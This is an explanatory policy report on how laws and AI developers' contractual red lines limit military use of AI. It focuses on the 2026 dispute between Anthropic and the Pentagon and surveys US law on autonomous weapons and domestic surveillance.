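# Legal prohibitions and developer red lines as limits on the military use of AI

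## The two positions and the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Legal prohibitions and developer red lines both limit how a military may use artificial intelligence that it buys from a private company. A legal prohibition comes from a constitution, a statute or a treaty, and applies no matter who built the system. A developer red line is a use that the developer refuses to support even where no law forbids it. Both sides accept that a military must use AI lawfully, but they disagree about whether a developer that sells to a military may refuse to support lawful uses.

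Early in 2026, that disagreement became an open conflict between Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). The Pentagon wanted a lawful-use standard, a contract term that lets the customer use an AI system for anything the law allows, usually worded as "all lawful purposes" or "any lawful use". Anthropic was willing to accept most of this but insisted on two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

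### Illegal, accepted and refused uses

A simple sorting of uses shows how narrow the difference is.

| Kind of use | Example | Under a lawful-use standard | With developer red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Domestic police work that the Posse Comitatus Act, a limit on the military's role in law enforcement, does not permit | Excluded | Excluded |
| Lawful and accepted | Analysis of foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
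| Lawful but refused | Profiling Americans in bulk from records that the government has bought | Allowed | Excluded |

The two positions differ only on lawful uses that a developer refuses, and it is hard to decide which uses those are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that where such mass surveillance is legal, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. If every practice covered by that phrase were illegal, a ban would only repeat the law. A senior administration official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in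 AI safeguards dispute* complained of a considerable gray area around what Anthropic's two categories include.

The dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic would sell to the Pentagon, and later about what the government could do to a company that refused to change its terms. Neither side claimed that the Pentagon had to buy from Anthropic. Amodei said the department had the right to choose its contractors and offered to help with a handover to another supplier.

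### How a military buys a general-purpose model

Unlike a weapon built to a military's specification, a general-purpose model is already built when it reaches the military. The developer trains one system for a very wide range of tasks, and the customer connects it to its own data and tools. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced its contracts with the leading developers, it called its approach "commercial-first" (CDAO, 2025). The model often arrives inside another company's product. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, while versions built for national security customers ran on Amazon's cloud, according to Anthropic's announcement of its own contract.

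The purchasing route affects whether the agency or the vendor must bargain for the terms it wants. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, outlined the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The most common is an ordinary commercial purchase under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. The vendor's standard terms, including its restrictions, are the starting point, and an agency that wants broader rights must negotiate them. Much the same applies when an agency adds AI features to an office software licence it already holds, or orders from a catalogue whose terms the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, has settled in advance. A fully negotiated procurement gives the agency more room to shape the terms, but it is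 slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction" agreement, which Congress created for research, prototypes and some follow-on production. These agreements mostly fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, notes that they do not always carry the clauses found in a standard contract, so contracting officials must decide which protections to write in. This leaves room for a developer to add restrictions or for the government to secure broad rights. The Pentagon used this form for its 2025 agreements with Anthropic and three of its competitors.

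### What a usage policy is

A usage policy is a developer's written list of what customers may and may not do with its models. It binds customers through contract. For instance, Anthropic's terms for resale to government require customers to comply with its usage policy when they use the service.

Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* would rule out much of what an army does. Users may not design weapons, write targeting or fire-control software, or track people without their consent, and the policy lists battlefield management among the forbidden kinds of tracking. However, the policy lets Anthropic agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives a modest example, in which selected agencies could analyse foreign intelligence while the bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and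 malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the policy went further, allowing offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The best record of this policy is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that Anthropic later brought. The facts it sets out are undisputed except where noted.

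Anthropic monitors how ordinary customers use its models and can suspend their accounts. The court found, however, that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, and that its policy for military work was a purely contractual limit, which it could not enforce by technical means.

### Law, military policy and contract

Three kinds of rules can restrict the same use of AI, and they differ in who can change them. Law binds the government regardless of its contracts. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, applies to a Pentagon analyst whether or not a software supplier mentions it. Changing a statute takes an act of Congress.

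Military policy consists of rules the Pentagon sets for itself. The best-known example here is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Such a directive can be strict and detailed, and officials have to follow it, but the Pentagon can rewrite it or grant exceptions.

A contract term is narrower than a statute or regulation because it binds only those who signed the contract. The Pentagon's agreement with one developer does not bind other developers, and a later contract may drop the term. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that the United States has nevertheless come to rely on such bilateral deals, instead of statutes and regulations, for rules on military AI. But a contract can cover uses that neither Congress nor the Pentagon has restricted. This makes it the natural place for a developer to set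 red lines, and it is why the 2026 dispute was over contract language.

### The dispute, July 2025 to February 2026

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's was a two-year prototype agreement. Both of Anthropic's restrictions were in force at the time, and the Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting.

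The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for the department's staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept use "for all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

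On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a six-page memorandum to senior leaders and commanders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He ordered an "AI-first" fighting force. Most of the memorandum concerns speed, with plans for seven flagship projects, more computing power, and new commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. Near the end, under a heading on "responsible AI", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services.

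Hegseth did not define "lawful" in the memorandum or name anyone to settle disagreements over its meaning. Tillipman reads the phrase about usage policy constraints as covering technical safeguards, such as a model's trained refusals, as well as contracts. The memorandum also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements that do not come from statute, which shows how much easier it can be to set aside a military policy than a law.

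Tillipman traces the conflict to this memorandum, but the court's chronology puts the start earlier, since the Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for the same concession in the autumn. The memorandum turned a demand in one negotiation into a standing order for all of them, with a deadline, which left officials less room to grant an exception. In a speech that month, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department employs securely and within the laws governing its activities. He added that the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

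By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing all four developers for the same terms. The official who spoke to Axios claimed that one of the other three had agreed and that the remaining two were more flexible than Anthropic. The official also said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic flatly denied this. The government later cited an incident of this kind in court, but it did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any sanctions, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

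Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He then set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by then, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the department exclude the company from sensitive systems on security grounds. It might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that week that Anthropic was the only one of the four developers still not supplying the military's new internal network.

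On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to drop Anthropic's exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and judged current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" in selecting and engaging targets. He did not object to the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defense.

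At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others already relying on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from any commercial activity with the company. The California court held these measures unlawful in August 2026. However, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge under a separate supply chain statute in September.

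OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon the same day and published parts of it on February 28. The contract allows use "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nonetheless names three red lines, against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. It says its own technical safeguards will help enforce them. Tillipman found no free-standing right in the published wording for OpenAI to prohibit otherwise lawful uses, which is the right Anthropic had sought.

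### The decisions behind a limit

A developer, procurement official or legislator who wants to set such a limit must first establish what the law already forbids in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, because only then is it clear what a red line would add. They must then decide whether to stop at the law or also refuse some lawful uses. If they refuse some lawful uses, they must define the line precisely enough for an officer or engineer to apply it to a particular task, and the terms "mass" and "fully autonomous" are not precise enough on their own. The contract must then say who interprets the line and what follows from a breach. Someone must also be able to detect a breach, which Anthropic could not do by itself because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The developer must also decide in advance what it will do if the government rejects the limit and uses its powers against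 the company. The final decision is whether to ask a legislature to write the limit into law, where it would bind the military whichever company supplied the model.

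## What the law already forbids in autonomous weapons

A developer's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human deciding on the particular target, adds a limit only where the law would have allowed them. No treaty binding the United States and no American statute bans such weapons as a class. Whether a given attack is legal depends on general rules of war, most of which are much older than AI. American forces must also follow the Pentagon's own rules.

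### Four ranks of rules

A military lawyer checking whether American forces may use a weapon in a certain way can start with treaties and customary law, then move down to statutes, Pentagon directives and finally rules of engagement, which are orders on when and at whom particular forces may fire. Each level can add restrictions but cannot permit anything a higher level forbids.

| Rank | What it contains on autonomous attacks | Who can change it | How quickly |
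|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty and customary law | General limits on attacks, with no ban on autonomy as such | States acting together; one state can leave a treaty | Years or decades; leaving the Geneva Conventions takes at least a year, and longer in wartime |
| Statute | Punishment for war crimes; duties to report to Congress | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Usually months, often through the yearly defense act |
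| Pentagon directive | Rules for designing, testing and approving weapons | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Weeks or months, and less for a waiver |
| Rules of engagement | Limits on targets, places and methods in one operation | The president, the secretary and commanders | Days or hours |

Customary law consists of practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally binding. It matters here because the United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty with the fullest written rules on attacks. The United States accepts the protocol's main principles as customary law but disputes some details.

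Only treaties, custom and statutes are law in the ordinary sense. An officer who ignores a directive or the rules of engagement may be disciplined, or even court-martialed for disobeying orders, even if the attack broke no rule of war. A contract that permits "any lawful use" therefore might not require compliance with directives and rules of engagement unless its wording includes them.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

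Three principles of the law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war, apply most directly to a weapon that picks its own targets. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that these principles bind the people who use a weapon and do not require the weapon itself to make legal judgments. A commander therefore has to know enough about how the weapon will behave to make those judgments before releasing it.

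The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a delivery van qualifies only through its use, for instance while it carries mortar shells. A sensor that recognises shapes cannot detect what is inside the van. People are even harder to classify, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them helpless. Since July 2023 the *Law of War Manual* has also instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, so a system that fired whenever it was unsure would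 be very hard to use lawfully.

How much this demands depends on the surroundings. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience as an Army Ranger in Afghanistan that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from context. People also get this wrong. In 2009, after 20 hours of fighting, Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, and two Rangers were wounded. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so it does not require perfection from a person or a machine, and an honest, reasonable mistake is not a war crime.

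Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Software can help estimate the harm, for example by counting the people near a vehicle, but the military advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage an hour before an enemy column crosses it, but almost none once the column has crossed. The law sets no ratio between civilian lives and military advantage, so there is no formula to program. A commander can set limits beforehand, such as no attack within 200 metres of a building, but those limits have to hold for every attack the weapon might make, and they become less dependable the longer the weapon searches.

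The third principle requires attackers to take feasible precautions, meaning those practicable in the circumstances. They must do what they can to verify the target and choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Someone watching a video feed can call off the attack when a school bus turns into the street. If nobody is watching, either the weapon has to detect the change and stop, or the commander has to confine it to a time and place where such a change is unlikely.

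### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has no such treaty duty, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. The Pentagon could in principle end or narrow that policy without leaving any treaty.

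Lawyers in the military services carry out the reviews. They ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, as with blinding lasers, whether it is of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that users cannot direct it at a specific military objective.

An autonomous weapon can pass this test fairly easily, because reviewers judge the weapon and not each later attack. A system that recognises warships by their hulls and radar emissions could pass because it can be used lawfully in the open ocean, but a commander could still break the law by releasing it in a crowded harbour. Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews, so outsiders seldom learn what conditions the lawyers attached.

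A review assesses a weapon as it stands on a certain day, but a later software update can change how the weapon picks out targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon's own rules require new testing after changes to a system's operating state, including changes caused by machine learning. Hegseth's 30-day goal for fielding new commercial models would leave little time for this testing if such a model ever became part of a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports no public sign that the Pentagon uses Claude or any other frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) inside an autonomous weapon.

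### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A system is operator-supervised if a person can watch it and halt an attack. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected.

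Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon reads this phrase as covering wider decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require a person to approve each shot.

American officials have defended the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2018 paper the government explained that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. The argument is partly persuasive. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the useful human decision comes earlier, when someone switches the defensive gun to automatic. A planned strike on a building may leave hours for a person to examine the target. A single rule would be too strict for the ship or too loose for the building.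 But Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides it. It also noted that the 2023 text had "will" where the old one had "shall", the usual word for a legal duty. A Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide.

The directive is more exact about procedure. If a weapon requires senior review, three officials must approve it before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael's post). The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

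Developers must also test the weapon's hardware and software to show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators need training and an interface they can readily understand.

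The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or software that is not part of a weapon system. Some weapons that it does cover do not need the senior review, mainly semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend ships or bases by shooting down incoming missiles.

The exclusion of software outside a weapon system matters most to a company that sells a general-purpose model. Decision support, in which AI ranks or recommends targets and a person makes the final decision, can shape an attack without senior officials reviewing the model. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran. If a person made each of those decisions, the directive's approval process for autonomous weapons did not apply to Claude. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington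 research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that to keep up with AI. The update had to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", but Trump did not specify whether the approval process should become stricter or looser. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so some of the 2023 provisions may have changed.

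Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that month about the risks of a rapid rewrite, especially one that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, said any policy on this technology might be outdated within six months. That is a fair argument for a yearly review, but it also means a supplier cannot count on this year's safeguards to last.

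Congress has made it harder for the Pentagon to change its autonomous weapons policy quietly. The secretary of defense must notify the defense committees of any modification within 30 days and explain it. A later statute requires notice of waivers, and another requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. None of these provisions lets Congress veto the Pentagon's decisions.

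The 2023 text of the directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how to approve weapons that attack with no operator involved. When the revision came out, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which may describe what American forces do.

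*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by auditors at GAO. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

### A drone that loses its link to its operator

Suppose an operator sends an armed drone against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The enemy jams the radio link, but the drone keeps searching a fixed area and attacks any vehicle whose shape and heat match a stored signature.

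No treaty or customary rule forbids in itself the use of a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever matches a target signature, so whether an attack is lawful depends on the signature and the place. If the signature fits only one model of tank, and the drone is searching empty desert for half an hour, the attack is probably lawful. If it fits pickup trucks, which fighters and farmers both drive, and the drone is over a town, the attack is very likely unlawful, because nobody has directed it at a specific military objective and the commander could have foreseen that.

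Most real cases would lie between these two. A tank beside a clinic is a lawful target by nature, but the commander must consider proportionality before launch, because nobody can do so or call off the attack afterwards. Feasible precautions might therefore include searching a smaller area, searching for less time or instructing the weapon to stop when the link fails. A commander who could have taken these precautions without losing much military advantage, but did not, would struggle to defend the result.

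American statutes add little about autonomy. The War Crimes Act and the military's criminal code can be used to prosecute a person who deliberately sends a drone against civilians. Neither requires a human to choose each target, and a crime would be much harder to prove if a software error caused an attack that nobody intended.

Under the directive, the drone is still semi-autonomous if it only finishes an attack on a tank that the operator selected before the link failed. Once it starts choosing other vehicles, it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon should have put the design through senior review before fielding it. Designers have had notice of this problem since at least 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the original directive listed "communications degradation" among the causes of unintended attacks.

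*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a harder case, in which tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "particular formation" that an operator selected, but leaves unclear whether the scattered tanks still belong to that formation. On a generous reading, drones could search for any nearby tanks without senior review.

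Rules of engagement could determine what a drone does when it loses contact during a particular operation. If they require a person to identify every target, the drone must return or crash harmlessly. A commander facing heavy jamming might ask senior officers to remove that requirement, and they could agree the same day, provided the attack stayed within the law and the weapon's approved use.

Drones like this already exist. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the targets, and the drones could continue on their own after losing the signal. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U can choose and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones being used without a data link against convoys and retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts called them fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Jamming can cut the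 link to the operator, which gives an army a strong reason to let the weapon choose its own targets.

Under the rules of war, the drone's users may not aim it at civilians, release it where it cannot distinguish tanks from other traffic, or accept excessive civilian harm. The commander has to judge the value of the target, the size of the search area, the length of the search and how much uncertainty is acceptable. No binding rule sets a maximum error rate or requires a person to approve each attack. The rules of war also do not address whether the company that wrote the recognition software may refuse to supply it for this purpose.

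### How much the law already forbids

For people who want a developer red line, the most important fact is that there is no general ban on autonomous weapons. A military can lawfully build, test, approve and use a fully autonomous weapon. Just Security's article gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. Diplomats have discussed new limits for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. On this view, a developer that accepts the lawful-use standard concedes a great deal, because the Pentagon can change or waive the only American rules written specifically for autonomous weapons.

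Defenders of the existing law can argue that a general ban is unnecessary. The principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, including those with new weapons, and an unreliable system will fail to meet them wherever civilians are present. If Amodei is right that current models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, a commander who let such a weapon choose targets in a city would probably already be breaking the law. Anthropic's refusal would add little in that case. It would matter more at sea, in the air or against massed armour, where few civilians are present and an autonomous attack is easiest to justify.

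Both accounts are correct but incomplete, and better AI strengthens the case for a separate limit. As recognition software improves, more autonomous attacks become lawful without any change in the rules, but a red line that requires a human decision on each attack would still prohibit them. Amodei's objection rests largely on reliability, so it could weaken as the models improve.

The case for relying on existing law also depends on someone applying it honestly before each attack. Commanders and military lawyers do most of that work, and much of it stays secret. A developer normally sees neither the weapons review nor the rules of engagement, so it has little way of knowing whether the law forbids a particular mission.

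## What the law already forbids in domestic surveillance

The United States regulates surveillance of its own people in far more detail than it regulates autonomous weapons. Most of the surveillance rules control how the government obtains information, and far fewer control what it does with information it already holds, which is where a language model helps most. A developer's refusal to support mass domestic surveillance therefore repeats the law in some cases and goes well beyond it in others.

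American law has no category called "mass surveillance", and how a red line should define the term is a separate question. According to Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, the Pentagon may film everyone who walks up to its doors and match their faces against pictures of known terrorists, but it may not target Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants.

The rules on intelligence gathering matter to a company that supplies the Pentagon because the Pentagon includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. OpenAI's contract cites several of these rules.

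### The Fourth Amendment and phone records

Under the Fourth Amendment, the police need a warrant for most searches in criminal cases. A judge issues one only on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mainly asked whether the government intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, as it does when it listens in on a phone call but not when it watches someone walk down a street.

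In the 1970s the Court decided that people generally lose this protection for information they give to a business, because they take the risk that the business will pass it on. Under this third-party doctrine, investigators could get bank statements or lists of dialled numbers without a warrant.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, using a court order that required less than probable cause. The records contained nearly 13,000 location points. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. It reasoned that a phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes, and that nobody really chooses to share its location with the phone company. The majority called the decision narrow.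 It did not decide whether the police need a warrant for less than seven days of records, or consider collection for national security.

Lower courts have extended this reasoning. In 2021 a federal appeals court found that Baltimore's police had probably violated the Fourth Amendment by using aircraft to record people's movements across most of the city. Wittes writes that he knows of no law against filming road traffic from the air. He is probably right about filming one junction for an hour, but his claim is doubtful when the filming covers a whole city for months.

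### Wiretaps for intelligence and incidental collection

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after investigations showed that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and antiwar protesters. To wiretap someone inside the country for foreign intelligence under Title I of the act, the government must show a special court, which sits in secret, probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Each application covers a particular target for a set period, so Title I does not authorize bulk wiretapping of Americans.

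Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, does not require a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence instead send the court their procedures for choosing targets, handling what they collect and searching it. If the court approves, the agencies can pick targets themselves for up to a year and order American phone and internet companies to help. The targets must be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. Michigan Public (2026) reports that there are hundreds of thousands of targets each year.

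Many of those foreigners talk to Americans. If the NSA targets an engineer in Karachi who emails a cousin in Ohio, it also receives the cousin's messages, which is called incidental collection. The agency never targeted the cousin, and no judge considered whether there was reason to. It must follow court-approved limits on keeping and sharing the messages, but it does not have to discard them all.

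An analyst can later search the stored messages for the cousin by name. Lawfare notes that in 2022 the surveillance court found that the FBI had improperly searched for Americans about 278,000 times, partly because staff misunderstood the standard and partly because some databases included FISA material by default. Courts disagree about whether such a search needs its own warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a 2019 appeals court opinion and a December 2024 district court ruling in the same case support requiring one, but the surveillance court has rejected that view.

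The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which wants Congress to make Section 702 permanent, argues that a warrant rule would make intelligence collection harder, if not impossible. Defenders of warrantless searches often give the example of an American company that foreign hackers are attacking. The FBI may want to search for the company's name so it can warn the company, but has no probable cause to suspect it of anything. This is a good reason to exempt searches for victims from a warrant rule, but a weaker reason to let analysts search for anyone without a warrant.

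AI makes the definition of a search more important. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers of the blog, describes the rule roughly as letting the government keep what it gathers incidentally if it searches the material in a targeted way. Section 702 defined a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve information. If a model read every stored message and listed the people who seemed suspicious, government lawyers could argue that nobody had entered a term. The surveillance court might well reject that argument, but its rulings are initially secret, and the public often waits months for a redacted version.

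### Section 702 since June 2026

Section 702 has expired. In April, the U.S. Congress (2026) extended it from April 30 to June 12, but then failed to agree on a renewal. Collection has continued because the surveillance court had approved new year-long certifications on March 17, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire.

The legal basis for continuing until March 2027 looks fairly solid, despite doubts in Congress. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told The Washington Times (2026) that no court had tested this arrangement, and Senator Mark Warner warned that companies might stop cooperating for fear of being sued. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, points to a 2008 case in which Yahoo refused an order after an earlier law had lapsed, and the surveillance court held that the order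 was still valid. The Congressional Research Service adds that the current law expressly continues the companies' protection from liability. The court can also hold a company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.

After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate Title I order for each target. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds hopes to attach a renewal to the yearly defense act before the new Congress meets. Himes also wants a vote before then, because he expects the incoming Democratic majority to demand changes. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late November that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, opposes renewal without major reforms.

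Each of these changes would alter what a contract for "all lawful purposes" permits, without anyone amending the contract. Analysis of the same kind of email could be lawful in February 2027, lack legal authority in April and become lawful again in May.

### Executive Order 12333 and the Posse Comitatus Act

Much intelligence collection falls outside FISA, particularly when agencies intercept foreign communications abroad. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs this work. No court approves the collection in advance. Tapping a cable overseas can collect Americans' messages, as surveillance under Section 702 does. The order and the procedures under it restrict the targeting of Americans, but a president can amend the order unilaterally.

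The order could become more important if Congress does not reinstate Section 702. In June, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to find other ways to follow the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. A new order could not override the Fourth Amendment or the remaining parts of FISA, so it could not simply recreate the old programme inside the United States, but it could widen collection abroad.

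The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. An Army unit could not ordinarily search homes for a city police department, and using Claude or ChatGPT to plan the searches would not change that.

The Posse Comitatus Act does little to limit surveillance outside law enforcement. An intelligence analyst who studies Americans' travel for signs of foreign spying, for example, is not acting as a police officer. A separate statute lets the military pass information from its normal operations to civilian police. Congress has also made exceptions to the act. The best known is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops against rebellion and some violence within the country. None of these rules applies to civilian agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and a Pentagon contract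 would not restrict them either.

### Warrantless collection after September 2001

The government has collected Americans' records in bulk before, and for several years it relied on its own lawyers' opinion that this was legal. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain international communications without FISA orders and to collect records of phone calls and internet traffic in bulk. The records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what was said. About a month later, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, wrote that the president's constitutional powers allowed the programme.

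By early 2004 the office had a new head, Jack Goldsmith, who concluded that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis. James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway, and senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign. According to Astral Codex Ten, some who threatened to leave did not know what the programme was and assumed it must be very bad. Bush then agreed to changes.

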